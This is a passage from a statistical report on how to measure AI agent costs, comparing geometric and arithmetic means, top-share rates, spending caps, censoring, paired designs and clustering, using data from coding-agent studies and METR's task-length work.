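For a given X, the lognormal formula from the start of this report, Φ(σ − z), depends only on σ, so an evaluator can estimate the share by replacing σ with s. The standard error is about φ(σ − z) × σ/√(2n), where φ is again the height of the bell curve. At σ = 2.33, the top 1% holds 50% of the total, and with a sample of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

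This estimate has the same weakness as the model estimate of the mean. With the original ten task costs, the estimated share of the top tenth is 73%. If the cheapest task had cost a tenth of a cent, the estimate would rise to 94%, although the most expensive task would still account for 80% of actual spending.

The Pareto formula, p^(1 − 1/α) with p = X/100, applies only when the whole distribution is Pareto. If only the upper tail is Pareto, the share also depends on the overall mean. Suppose 1% of tasks cost more than $50, the tail above $50 has α = 1.5, and the mean over all tasks is $4. The tasks above $50 cost $150 on average, so they contribute $1.50 to the overall mean, or 37.5% of it. The Pareto formula would give 22%.

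Most people add up the largest 1% of the observed cases and divide by the observed total, without fitting a distribution. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, prove that this sample share is too low on average and rises towards the true share as the sample grows.

The ten task costs illustrate why the estimated share is too low. The nine cheaper tasks cost a total of $15.20. Suppose the most expensive task is equally likely to cost $10 or $110, an average of $60. At $60, its share of the total would be 80%. But its share is 40% at $10 and 88% at $110, so the average share is only 64%. When the share is already high, an unusually large case can't raise it much, but the absence of such a case can lower it a lot.

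Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, where the true top-1% share is 65.8%.

| Cases in the sample | Average top-1% share | Standard deviation between samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 16.0 points |
| 10,000 | 48.6% | 11.8 points |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 9.3 points |
| 1 million | 58.1% | 8.5 points |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 4.6 points |

Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cuts the average shortfall from 25 points to 12, and with 100 million cases it is still 5 points. The bias shrinks quickly as α rises and is small near α = 2. Taleb and Douady add that a lognormal distribution has the same kind of bias, which gets worse as the variance increases.

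Sample size alone can therefore make one agent's spending look more concentrated than another's. If two agents have identical cost distributions with α = 1.1, the expected top-1% share is 40.5% for the one with 1,000 logged tasks and 53.9% for the one with 100,000. A company's top-1% share could also rise as its monthly task count grows, even if its agent's behavior doesn't change.

Combining datasets raises the share too. If an evaluator has ten sets of 1,000 tasks, the top 1% of each set is its ten largest tasks. The 100 largest tasks in the combined data must total at least as much as those ten groups combined, because they can include more than ten tasks from the sets with the largest ones. The combined share is therefore at least as high as the average of the separate shares, weighted by each set's total. In the simulation, the combined share would average 48.6%, compared with 40.5%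 for the separate sets. For the same reason, a yearly share is not comparable to the average of twelve monthly shares.

Taleb and Douady apply this criticism to well-known claims about wealth and war. They object to year-to-year comparisons of the richest people's share of wealth that don't adjust for population size and total wealth. They also criticise Steven Pinker's use of data in which 2% of wars caused almost 80% of the deaths, because the number of wars is tiny for a distribution with such a heavy tail.

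Some of these datasets are complete. If a company has the cost of every task it ran last year, its top-1% share for that year has no sampling bias. Taleb and Douady accept such a figure as a description of the past but not as an estimate of the underlying risk. They compare it to an insurer's profits in a year with few claims, which are real but a poor guide to what the insurer should expect to pay. The same caution applies when a company uses last year's share to budget for next year.

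Taleb and Douady prefer to estimate α and the scale of the tail first, and then calculate the share from them. This method also needs care because the result is very sensitive to α. For a fully Pareto distribution, the top 1% holds 46% of the total at α = 1.2, 22% at α = 1.5 and 13% at α = 1.8. If 1.2 and 1.8 are equally plausible, the average share is 30%, well above the 22% calculated from the average α of 1.5. Taleb and Douady therefore recommend averaging the share over the plausible values of α, or using a value near the low end of the range.

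An evaluator who only wants to compare two datasets can make their sizes equal. If one agent has 1,000 tasks and the other has 100,000, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 1,000 tasks at random from the larger set, calculate the top-1% share each time and average the results. Both shares are then too low, usually by more for the agent with the heavier tail, so the comparison tends to understate a real difference between the agents.

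## Whether the cost of AI tasks meets the assumptions

Thelwall gave every simulated group a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, and expected that a different σ would not change the overall pattern of results. Measured costs of AI tasks are now available to test both the lognormal shape and the value of σ. Most come from coding agents, whose software logs every call to the model.

### What a coding session costs

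*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. A session is one continuous conversation with the agent and can contain many requests. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 665,453 model calls, up from about 357,000 in the paper. At July 2026 list prices, the median cost of a session is $0.79, the mean is $11.80, the 90th percentile is $14.30 and the 99th is $209.

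These figures allow a rough test of whether the data are lognormal. If they are, the ratios of the mean and the two percentiles to the median should all give the same estimate of σ.

- **The mean.** In a lognormal distribution the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. Here it is 14.9 times the median, and the logarithm of 14.9 is 2.704, so σ = √(2 × 2.704) = 2.33.
- **The 90th percentile.** It lies 1.28σ above the median on the log scale. It is 18.1 times the median, and the logarithm of 18.1 is 2.896, so σ = 2.896/1.28 = 2.26.
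- **The 99th percentile.** It lies 2.326σ above the median on the log scale. It is 265 times the median, and the logarithm of 265 is 5.58, so σ = 5.58/2.326 = 2.40.

The estimates are close. A lognormal distribution with the same median and σ = 2.33 would have a 90th percentile of $15.60 and a 99th of $178, so the real tail is slightly heavier. I don't think the gap between 2.26 and 2.40 means much, since the paper's smaller dataset gives 2.35, 2.41 and 2.44.

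The published figures give less information about costs beyond the 99th percentile. A Pareto tail is unlikely to start at the 90th percentile. In the paper's data, costs rise from $13.40 at the 90th percentile to $178 at the 99th, which would correspond to a tail index of about 0.89. If costs had kept rising at that rate, the 43 most expensive sessions would typically have cost more than the $40,431 that all 4,265 sessions cost together. The tail therefore probably thins out faster than a Pareto tail, as a lognormal tail does.

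The claim that the top 1% of sessions account for half of the spending comes from the fitted curve. The website's four figures show only that the share is between 18% and 86%. The share is at least 18% because the top 1% of sessions cost at least $209 each, which contributes at least $2.09 to the average of $11.80. It is at most 86% because the other sessions contribute at least $1.60.

The test also leaves out the cheaper half of the sessions, because neither source gives a cost percentile below the median. The nearest substitute is the number of tool calls per session (commands the agent runs, files it reads and so on). Zhu and colleagues report 8 at the 25th percentile, 25 at the median, 176 at the 90th and 1,438 at the 99th. Measured from the median, σ is 1.69 using the 25th percentile, 1.52 using the 90th and 1.74 using the 99th. The amount of work per session is therefore roughly symmetric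 on the log scale, and costs may be too.

### Requests and single model calls

The same data can also be split into requests, which run from a user's message to the agent's final response, or into single model calls. The last column shows how many cases the arithmetic mean needs for each case the geometric mean needs, using the σ estimated from the mean.

| Unit | Mean | Median | σ from mean | σ from 90th percentile | σ from 99th percentile | Cases needed by the arithmetic mean |
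|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $11.80 | $0.79 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 42 |
| Request | $1.10 | $0.34 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 4.0 |
| Model call | $0.14 | $0.09 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.6 |

The costs of single calls have a σ close to the simulation's value of 1. These costs are so small that rounding to the nearest cent matters, so the σ estimated from the mean could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.03. For calls, the arithmetic mean does about as well as the top-50% rate, as it did in the simulation. It does worse than the top-10% rate for requests and worse than the top-1% rate for sessions. Thelwall's expectation about σ therefore fails for the arithmetic mean, which can rank anywhere from second place to last place depending on the unit.

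Session costs vary widely because sessions differ greatly in length. Half have no more than 15 calls triggered by a tool's result, while one in 100 has more than 1,100. Long sessions also tend to cost more per call, because the agent rereads the accumulated conversation each time. That rereading accounts for 58.6% of all spending. If every session instead had exactly 84 independent calls, which is about the average, cheap and expensive calls would partly cancel and session costs would have a σ of only about 0.13.

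Measuring the cost of a call and multiplying it by the average number of calls per session doesn't avoid the imprecision, because that average is itself hard to estimate.

Cost per call cannot substitute for cost per session, because the choice of unit can change which agent looks cheaper. In the paper's data, Claude Code cost about $8.50 per session and Codex about $11.20, but Claude Code cost 16 cents per model call and Codex 8 cents. The order reverses because Codex averaged 136 calls per session and Claude Code 52. The developers chose which agent to use for which work, so neither comparison establishes which agent is cheaper for the same job.

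### Weekly spending by engineers

A company may care more about each employee's total spending than about the cost of individual sessions. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. They measured each engineer's use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Among weeks in which an engineer used any tokens, the 10th percentile was 0.05 times the median and the 90th was 5.3 times the median.

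In a lognormal distribution, those two percentiles are equally far from the median on the log scale. The 90th is 5.3 times the median, so the 10th should be 1/5.3, or 0.19, times the median. The actual figure is just over a quarter of that. The lower half of the data implies a σ of 2.3 and the upper half a σ of 1.3, so a single lognormal distribution does not fit.

Engineers' totals over the five weeks show the same pattern, with the 10th and 90th percentiles at 0.06 and 4.3 times the median. The share of tokens used by the heaviest third of users, 79% in the study, also supports this shape. A lognormal distribution with the same distance between its 10th and 90th percentiles would put that share at 89%. Two half bell curves joined at the median on a log scale, with a σ of 2.2 below it and 1.14 above, would put it at 80%.

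This joined curve suggests that the long lower tail would pull the geometric mean down to about two thirds of the median, so it would no longer estimate what a typical engineer uses. The tail would also make the geometric mean noisier, but would barely affect the arithmetic mean. If one group of engineers used a fixed multiple of another group's tokens, detecting the difference would take only about 4% more engineers with the arithmetic mean than with the geometric mean. For a lognormal distribution with the same standard deviation on the log scale, it would take almost six times as many.

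The top-10% rate would need about 1.3 times as many engineers as the geometric mean, and the top-1% rate about six times as many. These figures are rough because the study reports no percentile above the 90th, and a few extreme users could make the arithmetic mean much less precise. Even so, a wide spread on the log scale favours the geometric mean only if it comes from the upper tail as well as the lower one.

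One likely reason for the long lower tail is that JetBrains let engineers decide how much to use the agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that the heaviest users stayed largely the same from week to week, and that knowing which engineer a week belonged to explained 79% of the variation in spending. The data therefore combine habitual heavy users with people who barely used the agents. (The percentiles leave out weeks with no spending, which the next section covers.)

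This result doesn't contradict the session costs, which come from different people and use a different unit. But it shows that testing only the upper half is a weak check, because the median and 90th percentile alone would have made the JetBrains data look lognormal, with σ = 1.3.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Much of the variation in cost comes from differences between tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured how much variation remains when an agent repeats the same task. He ran the model Kimi K3 on five software problems, each with 12 descriptions and three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated every combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs.

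Repeated runs of the same combination had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which corresponds to a standard deviation of log cost, σ, of about 0.29. If costs are lognormal, about two thirds of runs would cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the median. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so averaging the costs and averaging their logarithms give similar results. The arithmetic mean is only about 4% higher than the geometric mean and needs about 4% more runs for the same precision. A top-1% rate would still need 14 times as many runs as the geometric mean if costs are lognormal.

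Equal σ is also a good approximation here. The median geometric standard deviation ranged from 1.29 to 1.40 across the task descriptions. When Smékal compared combinations with different average costs, the standard deviation in dollars grew with the average raised to the power 1.08. A power of exactly 1 would mean constant σ. At 1.08, a tenfold increase in average cost raises the standard deviation about twelvefold, so σ grows by only about a fifth.

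One of Smékal's main results is that cutting a full task description to a short user story raised the geometric mean cost by 29.7%. Because σ hardly changed, the expected bill should rise by about the same percentage.

The differences between tasks were much larger. The five median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, which corresponds to a σ of about 1, though five tasks are too few for a good estimate. Running one task many times therefore gives a very different cost distribution from running many tasks once.

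In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used far more tasks, running eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Their best-known finding is that token use can differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs on the same problem. On average, though, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem used only about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

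The twofold gap agrees well with Smékal's result. The largest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 2.06 standard deviations above the smallest. A twofold gap is 0.69 in natural logarithms, so σ is about 0.69/2.06, or 0.34.

The 30-fold gap is the largest found in a very large number of comparisons. Eight models and 500 problems give 4,000 sets of four runs. If every set were lognormal with σ = 0.34, the largest gap within a set would probably be about sevenfold, so chance alone does not explain a factor of 30. A few problems with more variable runs could explain it, because if σ were 0.8 for 200 of the 4,000 sets, about three of those 200 would show a gap of 30-fold or more. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 30-fold gap is between two runs of the same model. If it isn't, part of the gap is a difference between models.

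For a buyer, the twofold figure is a better guide to what happens when an agent repeats an ordinary task, but the 30-fold figure shows that a budget based on one run can occasionally be badly wrong.

### Whether two agents have the same σ

The assumption that agents have equal σ matters more as σ grows, because the arithmetic mean is the geometric mean multiplied by exp(σ²/2). Suppose two agents have the same geometric mean, but one has a σ 10% lower than the other's. At the σ found for repeats of one task, the agent with the larger σ would have an arithmetic mean less than 1% higher. The difference would be 9% for model calls, 25% for requests and 67% for sessions. Detecting a 10% difference in σ takes about 700 sessions per agent, so a small evaluation could easily miss a difference that matters to the buyer.

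Bai and colleagues provide only part of the evidence needed. For all eight models, the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, which suggests that repeats have a similar σ across models. A comparison over a whole benchmark also depends on how each model's costs vary from problem to problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used on average less than 0.5 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

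That could reflect a difference in σ, but Kimi-K2 also used more tokens on the problems it solved. The same percentage rise on failed problems would therefore add more tokens for Kimi-K2, without making the two models' σ differ. To tell whether σ differs, we would need each model's average token use on solved problems as well as the increase.

Other data suggest more clearly that the spread differs between models. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how many tokens models use on mathematics problems, found that Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had heavy upper tails, while GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus-4.7 used relatively few tokens on most problems. The shapes also differed between GPT and Gemini models, so a single σ cannot describe both. GPT models used steadily more tokens as problems became harder, whereas Gemini models used about 20,000 tokens on most problems, then jumped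 to their limit on the hardest ones.

Models can also differ in how strongly their costs depend on the material they work on. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had three models review and fix the same 465 proposed code changes. For each extra point on a 1-to-10 scale of how easy the affected code was to maintain, the least sensitive model used 3.5% fewer tokens and the most sensitive used 6.1% fewer. That amounts to 22% and 35% fewer tokens for typical healthy code, which scores 9.7, than for typical unhealthy code, which scores 2.8. This difference between models would add little to a σ near 1.

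The type of task also matters. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports the cost of three runs of a theorem-proving system. The standard deviation of the total cost over three benchmarks was 9.2% of the mean, but for one model on ten problems about algorithms it was 34%, which the paper attributes to proofs of very different lengths. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but σ may depend on the benchmark as much as on the agent.

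*Insights Generator* (2026) contains a case where unequal spreads reverse a comparison. It tests five systems that look for problems in the logs of AI agents, with three runs on each of two benchmarks. Two of the systems had these costs:

| System | Arithmetic mean | Range over six runs | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | $44.21 | $12.17 to $81.55 | at most about $35 |
| CC Subagents | $38.09 | $33.00 to $42.95 | about $38 |

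The paper doesn't give the geometric means, but we can estimate them closely enough from its other figures. Insights Generator's cost averaged about $17 per run on one benchmark and $71 on the other. The geometric mean of those two averages is about $35, and the geometric mean of the six runs cannot be higher. CC Subagents' costs varied so little that its arithmetic and geometric means are almost equal.

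Insights Generator is therefore more expensive by the arithmetic mean and cheaper by the geometric mean. The ranking differs because one benchmark had much longer logs. A buyer would learn more from separate averages for the two benchmarks than from either overall mean.

### How much of the simulation's ranking survives

The geometric mean's advantage in precision over the top-X% rates holds up best. For lognormal costs, this advantage does not depend on σ, so it applies to calls, requests and sessions alike, to the extent that their costs are lognormal. The ranking of the rates also holds up, with the top-50% rate the most precise and the top-1% rate the least. Even in the lopsided JetBrains data, the top-1% rate is far less precise than the geometric mean, although the published percentiles are not detailed enough to show where the top-50% rate ranks.

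The arithmetic mean's rank in precision depends on the unit being measured. It is nearly as precise as the geometric mean for repeats of one task, and perhaps for engineers' total spending, but it is the least precise of the five statistics for whole sessions. Before relying on the simulation's ranking, an evaluator should therefore estimate σ for the unit that matters to the buyer and check percentiles on both sides of the median.

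The assumption of equal σ has the weakest support. It holds well when one model repeats a task under different descriptions, but the evidence from different systems mostly contradicts it. When σ differs, the agent with the lower geometric mean can have the higher bill, as system B did.

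## Failed runs, spending caps, zeros and repeated tasks

Even if two agents' costs are exactly lognormal with the same σ, these statistics can also depend on which runs the evaluator counts, what the spending limit is and whether both agents attempt the same tasks.

### Costs of zero

Recorded costs can be zero, which a lognormal distribution does not allow. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which compares the software that connects a model to its tools, records zero tokens for runs that crash before the first call to the model. One such run makes the product of all the values in the dataset zero, so the geometric mean is also zero.

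The usual fix for zeros, as with citation counts, is to add 1 to each value before taking logarithms and subtract 1 at the end. For costs, the result depends on the currency unit. Suppose three tasks cost $0, $0.10 and $10. In dollars, the logarithms of 1, 1.10 and 11 average 0.831, which gives exp(0.831) − 1, or $1.30. In cents, the logarithms of 1, 11 and 1,001 average 3.10, which gives 21 cents.

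The choice of unit can change which agent looks cheaper. An agent that spends $0.50 on each of the three tasks has a result of $0.50 in either unit, so it looks cheaper than the first agent in dollars and more expensive in cents. As the unit gets larger, the first agent's result approaches its arithmetic mean of $3.37, because ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x when x is small. The result approaches zero as the unit gets smaller.

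Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) note in *COCO* that logarithms are meaningful for quantities that have a true zero and can be divided by one another. Adding a dollar to each cost distorts the ratios between them. A $1 task costs ten times as much as a ten-cent task, but after the addition the figures are $2 and $1.10, a ratio of only about 1.8.

Reporting the zeros separately is safer. In the example, that means reporting that one task in three cost nothing and that the other two had a geometric mean of $1. The JetBrains percentiles in the previous section cover only weeks in which an engineer used some tokens, so anyone budgeting from them also needs the share of idle weeks. If idle engineers started using a new tool occasionally, the geometric mean among active users could fall while total spending rose.

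### Cost per success

Failed runs cost money but produce nothing the buyer wanted. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the buyer restarts the agent until it succeeds. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before the success. If failed attempts cost F on average and successful ones cost S, the expected cost of a success is

S + F(1 − p)/p = (pS + (1 − p)F)/p.

The numerator on the right is the average cost of all attempts, so cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes. Hansen and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare the running times of optimisation algorithms. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies it to language models and assigns an infinite cost to a model that never succeeds.

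*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent spent an average of $0.52 per task and solved 76.67% of them, so each solved task cost $0.68. The cheapest agent spent $0.10 per task and solved 65.67%, or $0.16 per solved task. Both calculations need the arithmetic mean, because dividing a geometric mean by the success rate doesn't give the actual cost per solved task.

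*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) takes the opposite approach and averages costs over completed runs only, arguing that mixing in failures produces a figure that describes neither group. It reports completion rates and the cost of failure separately. In its data, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. If these medians were averages, an agent that succeeded half the time would use about 263,000 tokens per success, more than three times the average for completed runs. At a 90% success rate, it would use about 102,000, or 25% more. The average over completed runs is therefore a reasonable estimate of the total cost per success only when the agent rarely fails.

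Cost per success also depends on how many attempts the buyer allows. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, imagines that half of all tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and the rest have a 0.1 chance. If each attempt costs $1, one attempt per task gives a cost per success of $1/0.5, or $2. Retrying each failure once raises it to $1.50/0.59, or $2.54, because 90% of the tasks that fail the first attempt are hard ones. Retrying until every task succeeds costs an average of $1.11 for an easy task and $10 for a hard one, or $5.56 overall.

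Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software problems. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. The few extra completions from the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. A cost per success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed.

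### Spending caps

Suppose session costs are lognormal with a median of $0.79 and σ = 2.33, like the TraceLab sessions, and a spending cap stops any session whose cost reaches $50. Fewer than 4% of sessions would reach the cap.

| | No cap | Capped sessions counted as $50 | Capped sessions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $11.80 | $5.30 | $3.60 |
| Geometric mean | $0.79 | $0.76 | $0.65 |
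| Median | $0.79 | $0.79 | $0.71 |

The cap cuts the arithmetic mean by more than half but the geometric mean by only 3%. It also greatly reduces the number of sessions needed to estimate the arithmetic mean with a standard error of 10%, from 22,700 to about 450. The $5.30 is the right figure for a company that will use the same cap, although some of its sessions will end with the work unfinished. For a company without a cap, $5.30 is a lower bound.

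A cap can also reverse a comparison. Systems A and B, from the section on what each statistic measures, have arithmetic means of $1.65 and $2.88. With a $3 cap per task, the means are $1.30 for A and $1.24 for B, because the cap removes most of B's expensive tail.

Caps sometimes apply to only some of the systems in a comparison. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks from robotics software, gave every agent an hour per attempt but set a $20 spending cap only for models running in Claude Code. A cap that applies to every system can still affect them unequally. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, a 30-minute limit stopped 2.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs and 48.4% of GLM-5's. GLM-5's median run lasted 1,734 seconds, just under the 1,800-second limit. If more than half of its runs had reached the limit, even the median duration would have been unknown.

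Statisticians call a capped cost right-censored because we know only that the true cost is at least as large as the recorded one. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use this partial information. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the fraction of runs that would cost more than each amount. At each cost where a run ended by itself, the method calculates the fraction of runs reaching that cost that continued past it. It then multiplies these fractions up to a given amount to get the estimate for that amount. A run that the evaluator stopped at $20 counts as continuing up to $20 and then leaves the calculation.

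The area under the curve up to $20 is the restricted mean, which is the average cost with costs capped at $20. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both the curve and the restricted mean for the number of steps agents take before ending an episode, with a limit of 20 steps. In a comparison like *Robo-SWE*'s, an evaluator could calculate every system's restricted mean with a $20 cap and count any success that cost more as a failure.

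Kaplan–Meier curves can't describe costs above the highest cap. They also assume that runs that were stopped at a given cost would have continued much like the other runs that reached that cost. This assumption can fail badly when the decision to stop depends on how the run is going.

### METR's task lengths

That difficulty affects METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the length of most tasks to the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed them. It reports that these times were roughly lognormal and that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the arithmetic mean. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still uses this rule.

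In January 2026, METR estimated that the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Another analysis in March gives a way to check this. METR estimated there that individual times vary around a task's true length with a σ of 0.78. With many times per task, the arithmetic mean would be larger by a factor of exp(0.78²/2), or 36%. With only n times, the factor is about

exp(0.78²(1 − 1/n)/2),

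which is 22% for three times and 26% for four. So 25% is plausible for tasks with three or four successful attempts.

The arithmetic and geometric means are equal when a task has one successful attempt, but the arithmetic mean is higher when several successful attempts took different times. It would therefore overstate the length of tasks that several people had completed relative to equally long tasks that only one had. The geometric mean avoids this because METR's model uses the logarithm of task length, and the average log time is unbiased for any number of attempts. If every task length rose by 25%, every time horizon would also rise by 25%, and their doubling time would stay the same.

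Failed attempts create a censoring problem. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the two suites of longer tasks succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least about 2.9 hours. Someone who gives up after ten minutes adds very little information, but treating ten minutes as a lower bound never makes the task look shorter.

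Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many had little to do with the length of the task. Some people lacked the expertise or may have got bored, and the payment scheme encouraged them to give up early. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successes makes tasks look too short, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This would also make the models' time horizons too short.

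Random error in the lengths has the opposite effect on the most capable models. The tasks with the longest measured times are likely to include many that people happened to do slowly. METR estimated that correcting for this could cut the latest horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. It is not clear which error is larger.

### Two agents on the same tasks

Thelwall's simulated countries publish different articles, but evaluators usually give competing agents the same tasks. If the agents' costs on task i are aᵢ and bᵢ, the ratio of their geometric means is

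exp(average of ln bᵢ) / exp(average of ln aᵢ) = exp(average of ln(bᵢ/aᵢ)),

which is the geometric mean of the task-by-task ratios mentioned earlier. Differences in size between tasks cancel, as long as they affect both agents in the same proportion.

If two agents attempt the same tasks and their log costs have the same σ, the difference in log cost on a task has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their log costs. The variance is 2σ² if they attempt separate sets of tasks. A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of tasks needed to a tenth. At σ = 2.33, detecting a 22% difference in cost then takes about 210 tasks instead of 2,100.

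*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for benchmark scores and calls the gain in precision "free". The gain depends on how strongly the agents' results are correlated. (In Miller's worked example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.) Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success on the same tasks. If log costs were equally correlated, pairing would cut the number of tasks needed for the same precision by a factor of 3.7.

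Pairing helps every statistic, but it helps the geometric mean most. The table shows the number of tasks each statistic needs as a multiple of the number the geometric mean needs, assuming log costs are normally distributed with σ = 1.

| Statistic | Separate tasks | Same tasks, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Top-50% rate | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Top-10% rate | 2.9 | 10 |
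| Top-1% rate | 14 | 65 |

The rates gain less because they don't measure how far each task is from the cut-off. Two agents can have nearly identical costs on a task and still fall on opposite sides of it. The arithmetic mean therefore moves ahead of the top-50% rate. At σ = 2.33, though, it needs about 176 times as many tasks as the geometric mean, up from 42 times with separate tasks, because a few very expensive tasks account for most of the difference in dollars.

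### The code-cleanliness experiment

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used a paired design to test whether agents spend less on well-kept code. They prepared two versions of each of six software projects. Both versions behaved the same way, but one broke many more of the rules in SonarQube, a code analyser made by SonarSource, where both researchers work. Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in total.

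The pass rate was almost the same, at 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt added up the average input tokens for every task and found that the total was 7.1% lower on clean code. This compares arithmetic means, so tasks that use more tokens count for more.

The result is less clear at the level of individual tasks. Apart from six control tasks, the change in input tokens ranged from −47% to +44%, with a median of −4.5%. Clean code used fewer tokens on 16 of the 27 tasks, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 44% of the time. The range suggests that the log ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 27 tasks, the standard error is about 0.05, so a 95% interval for the typical change would extend about 10% either way, and a saving of 4.5% could easily be noise.

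Pairing still lowered the standard error a lot. If costs vary between tasks with a σ of 1, two separate sets of 27 tasks would have given a standard error of about 0.27.

Running the same task more times only averages out the variation between repeats. Trivedi and Schmitt argue that the overall figures hold because they pool hundreds of runs, but most of the variance in the log ratios comes from real differences between tasks. Of ten repeats, the one that used the most tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest, which implies a σ of about 0.3 for repeats. After averaging ten runs on each version, this variation accounts for less than a third of the variance in the log ratios. The experiment therefore needed more tasks rather than more repeats.

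The experiment also dropped the 9.7% of runs that differed from the median of their ten repeats by more than 50%. For lognormal data, this rule drops more high values than low ones, because 1.5 times the median is much closer to the median on a log scale than half the median is. With σ = 0.3, about nine in ten of the dropped runs would be above the median. If messy code sometimes caused an agent to waste a huge number of tokens, the filter would hide much of that waste.

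### Many sessions from few people

The 660 runs are clustered, meaning that they fall into related groups. Thelwall warns of the same problem with research groups that write many of a country's articles.

Suppose each of m people contributes k sessions, the log costs have variance σ², and any two sessions from the same person have correlation r. The sum of one person's log costs has variance kσ² from the individual sessions, plus rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, or

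kσ²(1 + (k − 1)r).

Adding up m independent people and dividing by the square of the total number of sessions, n = mk, gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n)(1 + (k − 1)r).

The factor 1 + (k − 1)r is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 people, or about 99 each. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 10.8, so the sessions give as much information about the geometric mean as about 400 independent ones. The newer SyFI TraceLab data has 8,058 sessions from 52 people, equivalent to about 490 independent ones at the same r. Nearly twice as many sessions give only about a quarter more information. The equivalent number can't exceed the number of people divided by r, or 520 for 52 people, however many sessions each person contributes.

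With 490 independent sessions and σ = 2.33, a 95% interval around the geometric mean of $0.79 would run from about $0.64 to $0.97. Treating all 8,058 sessions as independent would give $0.75 to $0.83. The true interval is probably wider than either, because a few heavy users are likely to contribute a large share of the sessions, which increases the design effect.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.79, as the JetBrains data imply for weekly spending, the original 4,265 sessions would provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, though individual sessions probably vary more than weekly totals.

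Miller found that allowing for clusters of related questions made the standard errors on three language benchmarks 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters in the bootstrap, including all the repeated runs of a question. METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task.

Clustering reduces the geometric mean's advantage over the arithmetic mean. If the differences between people are also lognormal, a correlation of 0.1 between log costs at σ = 2.33 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.003 between costs in dollars. A person's habits affect all of their sessions but do little to predict the rare enormous ones that dominate the arithmetic mean. For the original 4,265 sessions, the arithmetic mean's design effect is about 1.3, and its variance is about 5 times the geometric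 mean's, compared with 42 times without clustering.

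## Whether the severity of AI harms meets the assumptions

Thelwall's assumptions are harder to test for harms than for costs. An agent's software logs the cost of every task in dollars, but nobody keeps a comparable log of harm, and incident databases mostly hold descriptions and ratings. The closest measured amounts are companies' losses from cyber incidents.

### Grades instead of amounts

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on ten kinds of harm, including physical harm and financial loss. A language model assigns the grades from reports in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public and experts. According to MIT, the model's grades match an expert consensus about as well as two experts' grades match each other.

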